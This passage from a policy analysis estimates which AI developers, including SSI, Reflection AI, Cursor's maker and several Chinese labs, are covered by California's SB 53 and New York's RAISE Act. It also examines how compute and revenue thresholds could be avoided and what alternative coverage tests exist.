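Mistral and Cohere have products and customers, and they have published the sizes of some models, which outsiders can use to estimate compute. Some start-ups have raised billions of dollars but have no products, customers or published model sizes. A company that builds on another developer's model may not disclose whose model it is. Chinese developers often publish detailed training figures, but a state would struggle to enforce its law against most of them.

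### Start-ups that train their own models

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in 2024 with a single planned product, a safe superintelligence. It has raised $7 billion and employs more than 50 people in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). One frontier training run would cost about 2% of that $7 billion, at the $139 million assumed earlier for 10^26 operations. One of SSI's investors said in late August 2026 that its first model would launch within days, but no launch appears to have followed, so SSI presumably has almost no revenue.

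If SSI has started a large enough training run, it is therefore perhaps the clearest example of a smaller frontier developer. Only an investor that controlled SSI could change its tier. Globes puts Nvidia's investment at about $5 billion. According to The Decoder, SSI's valuation had already passed $30 billion by its 2025 funding round, so $5 billion of new money would buy at most about 14% of the company. That is well below what control ordinarily requires, but if DIGIT adopted the presumption of control at 10% from New York's Insurance Law, Nvidia's revenue could make SSI a large developer.

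It is unknown whether SSI has started such a run. The Decoder reports that Google has supplied it with AI chips "in significant quantities". When NVIDIA (2026) announced a deal with SSI on 27 July, it said its Vera Rubin systems would increase SSI's compute by an order of magnitude. Sutskever said that SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up". These statements suggest that, as of July, SSI had yet to do its largest runs, but they don't indicate how large its earlier runs were.

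SSI's status cannot be determined, and that could remain true for as long as the company does not release its models. If SSI, whose staff are in Palo Alto, began a training run on 1 October and intended to take it to 3 × 10^26 operations, it became a frontier developer under SB 53 that day. Outsiders would have had no way to notice, because with no release and almost no revenue, SSI would not have to publish any document that revealed its status.

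SSI's research could also complicate the compute count. Globes reports that unnamed experts guess SSI's model can update its own weights while reading a document. Later modifications count toward a model's total, so a model released at 8 × 10^25 could cross the threshold if it kept learning during use. If each customer's copy learned separately, though, the copies would probably count as separate variants, and few would reach the threshold.

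Reflection AI has disclosed much more. It raised $2 billion in October 2025, as it announced in *Building Frontier Open Intelligence Accessible to All*. FutureSearch reports that the company was valued at $25 billion in April 2026, before new investment. According to Turing Post, Reflection released the weights of Beam, its first open-weight model, on 16 October 2026.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion pre-training tokens. These figures imply 3.3 × 10^24 operations under the standard formula, a thirtieth of the threshold. Reflection used 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for less than four weeks at 21% utilisation, which implies at most 7.8 × 10^24 operations in 16-bit arithmetic.

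Reinforcement learning may well have taken more compute than pre-training. Reflection ran it on about 10,500 GB300s for four weeks but did not state the number of operations. At the same 21% of top speed, those chips would have performed 1.3 × 10^25 operations in 16-bit arithmetic or 2.7 × 10^25 in 8-bit. To bring Beam over the threshold, they would have had to run at about three quarters of their top 8-bit speed throughout, which is not believable for work that is mostly generating text.

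The number of practice attempts, more than 100 million, supports the same conclusion. If 100 million attempts had each filled Beam's million-token context window, writing them and training on them would have taken about 1.9 × 10^25 operations by the standard formula, which leaves out some extra arithmetic for very long texts. The median attempt finished in about 12 minutes, so the real total is probably much lower.

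Reflection also trained a second specialist version for safety and distilled both versions into the final model. The laws leave unclear whether the compute used to train a teacher model counts toward the final model's total, but Beam would remain below 10^26 operations even if the second run were as large as the first.

Beam is therefore not a frontier model, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* adds that a larger model is already in training. Reflection has the compute for a frontier run. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reports that Reflection pays SpaceX's AI business $150 million a month from July 2026 through 2029. At the same assumed cost of $139 million per run, each monthly payment would cover roughly one run at the threshold if Reflection used the compute for nothing else.

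The new model would still need 700 billion active parameters, thirty times as many as Beam, for pre-training alone to reach 10^26 operations on the same 23.8 trillion tokens. Reinforcement learning could supply part of the compute, since Reflection reports that Beam kept improving as the company added more at that stage, "with no sign of a plateau".

Reflection's status cannot be determined while that run continues, because it depends on how much compute the company intends to use. If Reflection intends to pass the threshold, it is almost certainly a smaller frontier developer. It had no model of its own on the market until October 2026 and gives away Beam's weights under a permissive licence, so it is unlikely to have taken in $500 million this year. A purchase by Nvidia would immediately make it a large frontier developer. Turing Post mentions reports in October of talks about an investment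 or acquisition, but no completed deal.

Reflection has its own safety framework and hired outside firms to test Beam, though smaller developers don't have to have a framework or hire testers. The framework rates the model against four "systemic-risk categories", which is the European Union's term, so Reflection may have had European rules in mind.

It is harder to tell whether the laws cover Thinking Machines Lab. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded it in 2025 and raised about $2 billion in its first round. Its first product, Tinker, lets customers fine-tune other developers' open-weight models. The customer chooses the data and the method while Thinking Machines runs the chips, so the customer is probably the one training the model.

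Thinking Machines also plans to train at the frontier itself. NVIDIA has invested in the company and agreed to deploy at least one gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems for it, targeting early 2027. A gigawatt could power about 700,000 older H100 chips, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling and networking, and even those could perform 10^26 operations in four days. A plan alone doesn't make the company a frontier developer, and its status cannot be determined now. If it used that capacity for a single large run in 2027, it would become a frontier developer, probably a smaller one unless its 2026 revenue was surprisingly high.

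### Cursor and other companies that build on open models

Anysphere, the San Francisco company that makes the programming tool Cursor, is a well-documented example of a firm that further trains another developer's model and sells the result. It launched a coding model called Composer 2 in March 2026 without naming the model it was built on, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. A developer then found an internal identifier that pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI in Beijing. The company confirmed that it had used Kimi K2.5, and a co-founder called the omission "a miss".

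Neither state law would have required Cursor to name Kimi as its base model, because that is not one of the basic facts a transparency report must include. If the original developer's compute counts, outsiders would have to find out who that developer was before they could work out whether either law applies.

Cursor did more than light fine-tuning. *A technical report on Composer 2* (Rush) describes continued pre-training on a code-heavy mix of data, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning. Composer 2.5, which Cursor released in May, was built from the same Kimi checkpoint.

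By a rough estimate, training Kimi K2.5 took about 5.9 × 10^24 operations, including the training of the earlier Kimi K2. K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active, going by the figures for Composer 2.5 in *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Moonshot reported training K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens and K2.5 on about 15 trillion more.

Cursor vice president Lee Robinson said about a quarter of Composer 2's compute came from the Kimi base, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's own share of Composer 2.5's compute at 85%. The last two columns of the table below apply the two readings of the compute clause.

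| Model | Original run | Cursor's own compute | Total | Covered if only its own compute counts? | Covered if the original run counts too? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 5.9 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^25 | No | No |
| Composer 2.5 | 5.9 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.9 × 10^25 | No | No |
| Hypothetical: the work on Composer 2.5, applied to a larger base | 8 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | No | Yes |

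Neither Composer model is a frontier model under either reading. With a base as small as Kimi K2.5, the two readings give different results only if Cursor adds between 9.4 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations, which is unlikely. The difference matters much more for a company that starts from a very large model, as in the last row.

These figures are rough. Cursor's percentages might describe chip time instead of operations. If so, the true totals are probably lower, because chips do less arithmetic per hour in reinforcement learning than in pre-training.

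Cursor's next model changes the answer on whether the company is covered, even without the cumulative reading. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* said the company was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times more total compute. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* later reported that the model would use ten to twenty times the compute of earlier Cursor models, that training was under way, and that release was planned within weeks.

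The from-scratch model very probably makes Cursor's maker a frontier developer. Ten times the total for Composer 2.5 is about 3.9 × 10^26 operations, and if Cursor meant ten times Composer 2, the figure is still 2.4 × 10^26. Both are above the threshold of 10^26. Ten times Composer 2.5 would fall below it only if Composer 2.5 totaled less than 10^25 operations, but Cursor's own share would then be at most 41%, far below 85%.

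The Decoder also reports that SpaceX has bought Anysphere, so SpaceX's revenue puts Anysphere in the large tier. Before the purchase, its tier would have been less certain. Its revenue run rate passed $500 million in June 2025 and $1 billion that November, which puts its 2025 revenue somewhere near the threshold. Anysphere is very probably covered as a large developer under SB 53, and will be under the RAISE Act from January if New Yorkers can use the new model by then.

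Cognition, another maker of coding tools, developed its SWE-2.1 model in the same way as the early Composer models. AIAIAI.FYI's *Models & labs* reported in late November 2026 that Cognition had trained it with reinforcement learning on an open-weight Moonshot base. If only its own compute counts, Cognition is probably not covered, because it is very unlikely to have used more than 10^26 operations on reinforcement learning. If Moonshot's original training run counts too, Cognition can't tell whether California's law covers it without knowing how much compute Moonshot, a Beijing company, used.

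### Chinese developers

The estimates below cover some of the largest or most recent Chinese models with usable figures. Most of Epoch AI's figures come from its mid-2025 list of the largest models. The estimates for DeepSeek and Moonshot come from applying the standard formula to numbers the developers published in 2026.

| Developer | Model | Estimated operations | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | GLM-4-Plus | 3.6 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, low precision |
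| ByteDance | Doubao-pro | 2.5 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, from parameters and tokens |
| Huawei | Pangu Ultra | 1.1 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, from parameters and tokens |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro | About 9.4 × 10^24 | 49 billion active parameters, just over 32 trillion tokens |
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | Epoch AI |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 | 5.9 × 10^24 | 32 billion active parameters, about 30.5 trillion tokens |

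All six models are below the threshold of 10^26 operations, and the two from 2026 are below it by a factor of ten or more. Both of these are mixture-of-experts models with few active parameters. DeepSeek trained its earlier V3 model on 2,048 chips. At the 17% utilisation it achieved then, those chips would need four and a half years to reach the threshold.

Alibaba's figure is the least useful, because Qwen2.5 dates from 2024. Alibaba said that a later model, Qwen3-Max, had more than a trillion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, but it did not say how many parameters were active. Pre-training would have crossed the threshold of 10^26 operations only if about 463 billion were active, nearly half the model. If 5% were active, which is more usual, it would have taken about 1.1 × 10^25 operations. Alibaba now has newer models, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* compares Beam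 with one of them, Qwen 3.8-Max.

DeepSeek and Moonshot are probably not covered, though this is a little less certain for Moonshot because it has released newer models than K2.5. Alibaba and ByteDance have far more money for chips, and Epoch AI counted ByteDance among the seven developers with clear access to enough hardware for very large training runs. A model from 2024 is weak evidence of what either company can train now, so their status cannot be determined.

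If a Chinese company did train a frontier model, its tier would depend on its revenue. Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei each have annual revenue above $100 billion, so any of them would face the full set of duties. Z.ai and MiniMax, which both listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, reported 2024 revenue of about $43 million and $31 million. They would be smaller developers unless their sales have grown more than tenfold, which readers can check in the accounts they publish as listed companies.

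Independent labs can have affiliates too. Liang Wenfeng controls both DeepSeek and High-Flyer, a hedge fund that has reportedly managed around $10 billion. If High-Flyer charged 1% of assets a year and 20% of profits, a 30% return would bring in about $700 million, enough to make DeepSeek a large developer regardless of its own AI revenue. In a year with no gains, the fund would earn only $100 million. DeepSeek's duties in California could therefore depend on the fund's returns in the previous year.

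Moonshot's tier could depend on whether Alibaba, one of its investors, controls it. Alibaba disclosed in 2024 that it held about 36% of Moonshot, and later funding rounds have probably diluted that stake. Alibaba could still have control if it has the right to choose most of the board.

For either state's law to apply, the developer would also need a connection to that state. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes SB 53 as explicitly framed to apply beyond state borders, but a court would probably still look for some link to California. That link shouldn't be hard to find for a popular Chinese model, since people in both states can use DeepSeek's and Moonshot's chatbots or download the companies' model weights.

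Moonshot also does business with American companies. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), it said that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". Cursor and Fireworks are both in California, so Moonshot would find it hard to argue that its model reached the state without its involvement.

Penalties may be harder to collect from some Chinese developers than from others. Alibaba's shares trade in New York and it sells cloud services in the United States, so it has property and business to protect there. An independent lab in Hangzhou or Beijing may have neither, and the acts provide no civil penalty if its revenue is below $500 million. Customers are more likely to put pressure on such a lab. An American bank or software company that wants to use the model could make a transparency report a condition of the contract,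 which would probably influence the lab more than a letter from the Attorney General.

### Nonprofits and universities

Nonprofit and academic developers are probably not covered, because the models they have documented are much too small. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of 33 models above 10^25 operations included none from a university or a nonprofit research institute. OLMo 2 32B, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, took about 1.2 × 10^24 operations to train, roughly an eightieth of the 10^26 threshold. Apertus, which two Swiss universities and the country's supercomputing centre released in September 2025, took about 6.3 × 10^24 (70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens), or about a sixteenth of the threshold. New York's exemption for university research would matter only above the threshold, and Apertus's developers wouldn't qualify for it because they are Swiss institutions.

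## Training and business choices that keep a developer below the thresholds

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act has a general clause against avoidance, so a company can arrange its training or business to stay below a threshold as long as the definitions allow it. Versions of SB 1047, the vetoed bill, would have told courts to look past corporate structures that companies had set up to escape liability.

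### Training less and computing more per answer

The clearest way to stay below the thresholds is to train a smaller model and let it compute for longer on each question. This inference compute doesn't count towards the threshold of 10^26 operations, because running a finished model doesn't change it. Ansari found that the EU's AI Act, the revoked federal order and Britain's emerging code of practice also exclude it. Moving compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning doesn't help, because both laws count reinforcement learning.

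Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that in mathematics and coding, a developer can replace at least 99.9% of the training compute with 100,000 to a million times more inference. A developer can also run many small models in parallel. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) doubt that a system of hundreds of small models is less dangerous than one large model just because each took less compute to train.

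Whether a developer saves computation overall by training with less and using more for each answer depends on how many questions people ask. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 10^14 operations to write a 500-token answer. If a developer cuts training from 2 × 10^26 operations to 2 × 10^24 and compensates by using 1,000 times more operations per answer, the extra operations will equal the training savings after about 2 billion answers. The most popular chatbots may reach that number within days, while a lab that uses its model only for its own research may never reach it.

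### Distillation and the clause New York deleted

Distillation, in which a smaller model (the student) learns to imitate a larger one (the teacher), can greatly reduce the compute needed for training. Pistillo and Villalobos report that the best distilled models match ordinary ones with 60% less compute, and they use a tenfold reduction as an upper estimate. A 60% reduction would bring a model that would have taken 2 × 10^26 operations down to 8 × 10^25.

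When a developer distills a model, the teacher's training probably doesn't count towards the student's total training compute. Both laws include the compute used to change "a preceding foundation model", but distillation leaves the teacher unchanged. If a developer instead compresses a frontier model by deleting some of its parameters or storing them with fewer digits, the result is a modified version of the original, so the original training run still counts.

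New York's original act closed most of this gap. Under the New York State Legislature's 2025 text, a distilled model counted as a frontier model if the larger model it was distilled from was one and the compute for the smaller model cost more than $5 million. The act defined distillation as supervised training that uses a larger model, or its output, to produce a smaller model with "similar or equivalent capabilities". At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, so the clause could cover models trained with less than a twentieth of the usual compute threshold.

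The clause would have covered few start-ups, because the original act's duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the original test as also requiring more than $5 million on a single frontier model, but the bill applied that figure only to distilled models. A start-up that distilled one model for $6 million would have had no duties under the act until it had distilled 17 such models, for a total of $102 million. The clause mattered more to companies that were already large developers, because it extended their duties to their smaller models.

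New York's March 2026 amendment dropped the clause on distilled models when the state adopted California's definitions. Published accounts give no separate reason for the deletion. The deletion helps developers in any dispute in New York, because they can argue that the legislature had a rule for distilled models and chose to repeal it. That argument is slightly weaker because the legislature replaced the whole article at once.

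The benefit of distillation to a developer now depends on who trained the teacher model. A company that trained its own teacher with 3 × 10^26 operations "has trained" a frontier model and stays a frontier developer, even if it never releases the teacher. If it is large, it still needs a framework and must send the state summaries of the risks from using the teacher internally. But it doesn't need a transparency report for a student model below the threshold, so the public could be using a model with most of the teacher's abilities without a report on either model.

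A developer that trains a student model on the outputs of another company's teacher model is probably outside both laws. The leading labs' terms of service generally forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs, however, so contracts may still prevent this.

### Starting from, licensing or buying a model

A company that starts from another firm's open-weight model can use up to 10^26 operations of its own to train it further and stay outside the laws, unless the original training run also counts toward the threshold.

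A developer can also enlarge an existing model by adding parameters and continuing to train it, a technique called model expansion. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves 20–76% of the training compute. The compute used to train the smaller model still counts towards the larger model's total.

A company that only licenses a finished model avoids both laws completely because it did not train the model. Licensing also undermines the laws' purpose the least. If the model is above the threshold, the company that trained it is still a frontier developer, so the duties stay with the company that knows the most about the model.

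A company that buys a frontier model outright probably takes on no duties under the amended RAISE Act. The original act made the buyer the large developer if the seller transferred all its intellectual property rights in the model, but the amended act has no such rule. The seller remains a frontier developer for a model it no longer controls. Buying the whole developer doesn't have this effect, because the developer keeps its duties under its new owner.

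### Separate companies and joint training

Affiliates count towards revenue but not expressly towards compute, as AGORA's copy of SB 53 shows. A group that divides up its training may therefore change its status, though not always in the same way under both laws. In these examples, every group has revenue above $500 million:

| Arrangement | Operations | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A subsidiary trains the model alone | 2 × 10^26 | Covered as large | Covered as large |
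| One subsidiary pre-trains the model and a sister company continues the training | 9 × 10^25, then 3 × 10^25 | Uncertain | Probably covered as large |
| Two unrelated groups train one model together without forming a company | 7 × 10^25 each | Uncertain | Probably covered as large |
| Two unrelated groups set up a company, owned half and half, to train the model | 1.4 × 10^26 | Covered, but the tier depends on control | Covered, probably as large |

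Putting all the training in a separate subsidiary achieves little, because the parent's sales still make the subsidiary a large developer. The subsidiary still has to publish the framework, though the parent has no duties, so the state might have to collect penalties from a subsidiary with few assets. To escape the revenue test, the parent would have to give up control of the subsidiary, which is a much greater sacrifice than doing the paperwork.

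It is less clear whether sister companies can stay below California's threshold by dividing the training between them. The companies could argue that neither used 10^26 operations, and that the legislature included affiliates in the revenue test but not in the compute test. The state could reply that the compute counted for the sister company's model includes the original training run, that courts must interpret the act liberally, and that the two companies are really one business.

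Courts already have tools for the last argument. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several, including "piercing the veil", which holds owners responsible for a company they have misused, and the labour-law test for whether several firms are a single enterprise. They expect these tools to work unusually well in AI, because so few companies train at the frontier that a bad-faith split would be obvious. That seems right for a split with no business purpose, but less certain for a group that already had two research companies in different countries, since courts don't normally disregard a company's separate legal status just because it has sister companies.

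New York covers development split among companies better than California does, because New York's definition of a person includes joint ventures and groups "acting in concert". Two sister companies that hand a model from one to the other fit that description, as do two unrelated companies training to a common plan. If the group counts as the developer, its revenue presumably includes every member's. But a company that publishes its weights and a stranger who later fine-tunes them are not acting in concert, because they have no agreement.

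A joint company that has trained a frontier model and is owned equally by two others shows a gap in the revenue test, because neither owner can direct it alone. If a California court decided that neither owner controls it, the joint company could count as a smaller frontier developer even if its owners were two of the richest companies in the world. The court might also find that they control it jointly. In New York, the state could also treat the owners and the joint company as one group.

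### Timing revenue and staying out of New York

A developer with annual revenue near $500 million can remain a smaller developer for another year by delaying some sales. Suppose a lab expects $520 million in 2027 and agrees with customers to start $30 million of work in January 2028 instead of December. Its 2027 revenue is then $490 million, so it stays a smaller developer throughout 2028. At 5% interest, waiting a month for $30 million costs about $125,000, probably less than complying with the heavier duties for a year. But the postponed sales count towards 2028, which makes the delay harder to repeat, and some customers may go elsewhere. The work must actually start later, because recording a completed sale in the wrong year is false accounting.

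A developer can avoid the RAISE Act by keeping its model out of New York entirely. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes that California's law has no similar territorial limit, so a developer that does business in California would still need nearly the same documents. Leaving New York would spare it from registering, paying its share of DIGIT's costs and meeting the shorter deadline for incident reports, but it would lose its customers in a state with roughly 8% of the US economy and many of the largest banks.

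### How strong the incentive is

The maximum penalties are small compared with the cost of training. A $1 million penalty is about 0.7% of the $139 million assumed earlier for a run of 10^26 operations. *SB 53 FAQs*, written about an earlier draft of the bill, put the cost of such a run in the "high tens of millions of dollars", which would make the penalty slightly more than 1%.

Both laws set penalties per violation, so ten violations could cost a developer up to $10 million in California and $28 million in New York. Morrison Foerster gives New York's original penalties as up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one. Under those, ten violations could have cost up to $280 million, twice the cost of the run. The amendment therefore removed much of the financial incentive to stay below the law's thresholds or to comply with it.

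No one appears to have published a dollar estimate of compliance costs. Ten extra employees at $400,000 a year each would cost a large developer $4 million a year, about 3% of the cost of one training run at the threshold. Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* calls over-inclusion a "compliance tax" of risk frameworks, audits and reporting duties. California and New York don't require audits, so the burden is lighter there.

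The larger the training run a developer wants, the more performance it loses by staying below the threshold. Under the scaling law that Pistillo and Villalobos use, cutting a run from 1.05 × 10^26 operations to 10^26 increases the model's test loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text, by about 0.7%. Cutting a run from 5 × 10^26 to 10^26 increases it by about 27%. A company that would only just cross the threshold could rationally stay below it, but one that wants to compete with models several times larger would lose far more by doing so than it would save by avoiding the heavier duties.

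That calculation could change if lawmakers attach more obligations to the same definition. Maldonado notes that the Illinois law and the draft federal bill also use 10^26 operations. The examinations and compute limits in New York's proposed second RAISE Act would give companies a much stronger reason to stay outside the definition than today's disclosure rules do.

### Evidence of avoidance so far

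As of early December 2026, there appear to be no reports of a company limiting its training or withdrawing a model from either state because of these laws. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that no company has done so, because New York's law isn't in force yet, the state's Attorney General announced an enforcement unit only in November, and companies seldom explain why they chose a particular amount of compute.

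By contrast, at least two companies have pursued large training runs since SB 53 took effect. Cursor has begun one that very probably passes the compute threshold, and xAI has continued to train Grok 5.

Developers were also using less pre-training compute before either law applied. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, a month before Newsom signed SB 53, and Epoch AI estimates that it used less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes this to a shortage of chips and to reasoning methods that improved models with less compute, and doesn't mention regulation. Continuing the earlier trend would have required a training run of 10^27 operations, which might have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months.

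A company that limited a training run to avoid the laws would probably stop just below 10^26 operations, because cutting further would reduce performance without any legal benefit. The best estimates for Mistral Large 4, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Reflection's Beam are all well under half that threshold, so efficiency and limited budgets are better explanations than avoidance. However, outside estimates are too rough to show whether training runs cluster just below the threshold, so this test works only for developers that publish their compute figures.

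A developer's motive for staying below the thresholds doesn't affect whether the laws cover it. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that large pre-training runs had made AI relatively easy to regulate, because they required scarce resources that governments could track and produced results that governments could roughly predict. As capability comes to depend on other things, powerful models can fall outside the laws even if their developers aren't trying to avoid coverage.

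### Other ways to decide who is covered

Some proposals keep the compute threshold but count more compute toward it. Pistillo and Villalobos would either cover any model distilled from a teacher model above the threshold, much as New York once did, or lower the threshold tenfold for distilled models. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) supports counting teacher models' compute, and warns that leaving out recomputation and discarded branches of training would let developers "game the system".

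Counting more kinds of compute toward the thresholds makes it harder to decide what to include. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask what should happen if a covered model discovers a more efficient design and its developer uses that design to train a new model below the threshold. The new model benefits from the old one's compute, but every later model might too. Counting inference compute is also impractical because a developer can't know before training how much people will use the model.

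Capability tests would measure danger more directly. Maldonado wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. An early draft of SB 1047, which Pistillo and Villalobos quote, used a cruder test. It covered models that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained in 2024 with more than 10^26 operations. That test would now cover many ordinary models, so any capability standard needs constant revision.

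Ball and Ramakrishnan object that if finding a dangerous ability brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look for it. Outside testers could reduce this incentive, but they would need access to models that no law yet covers. Dangerous abilities may also appear during training, when they are hardest to measure.

One proposal would instead regulate companies according to how much they spend on AI research and development. Its sample text covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Spending on salaries, failed experiments and teacher models would all count, so choosing distillation over a large training run would make much less difference to whether a developer is covered. A lab with no sales would also be covered if it spent enough.

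A spending test would miss developers that build dangerous models on smaller budgets. A company that spends $400 million a year and trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations is a frontier developer now, but would fall outside the law if a $1 billion spending test replaced the compute test. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous abilities may spread to companies behind the frontier, and admit they have no very good answer. Covering developers that meet either the 10^26 threshold or a spending test would keep such companies under the laws. It would also require rules on what counts as AI research, since a company can often describe the same engineer's work as research or as product support.

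The remaining option is to let a regulator designate developers case by case. In the EU, the Commission can weigh several kinds of evidence about a model. Bommasani and colleagues note that a scientific panel can also alert the Commission to risky models that the numerical thresholds miss. In California, the draft that *SB 53 FAQs* describes would have let the state's Attorney General update the definition of a large developer, but the final act only lets the Department of Technology make recommendations.

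Designation by a regulator could catch a distilled model or a contrived corporate split without a new formula for each, but companies would find it harder to predict whether they were covered. ARI (2026), in a proposal for federal legislation, complains that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Courts might also resist such a power. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* discusses two changes in federal law that weaken agencies. Judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, and they expect Congress to clearly authorise decisions of major importance. Those rules don't bind state courts reviewing state agencies, but New York's courts have their own limits on agency policymaking. A designation power would therefore be safest if the statute listed the criteria, required the regulator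 to give reasons and let the company appeal.
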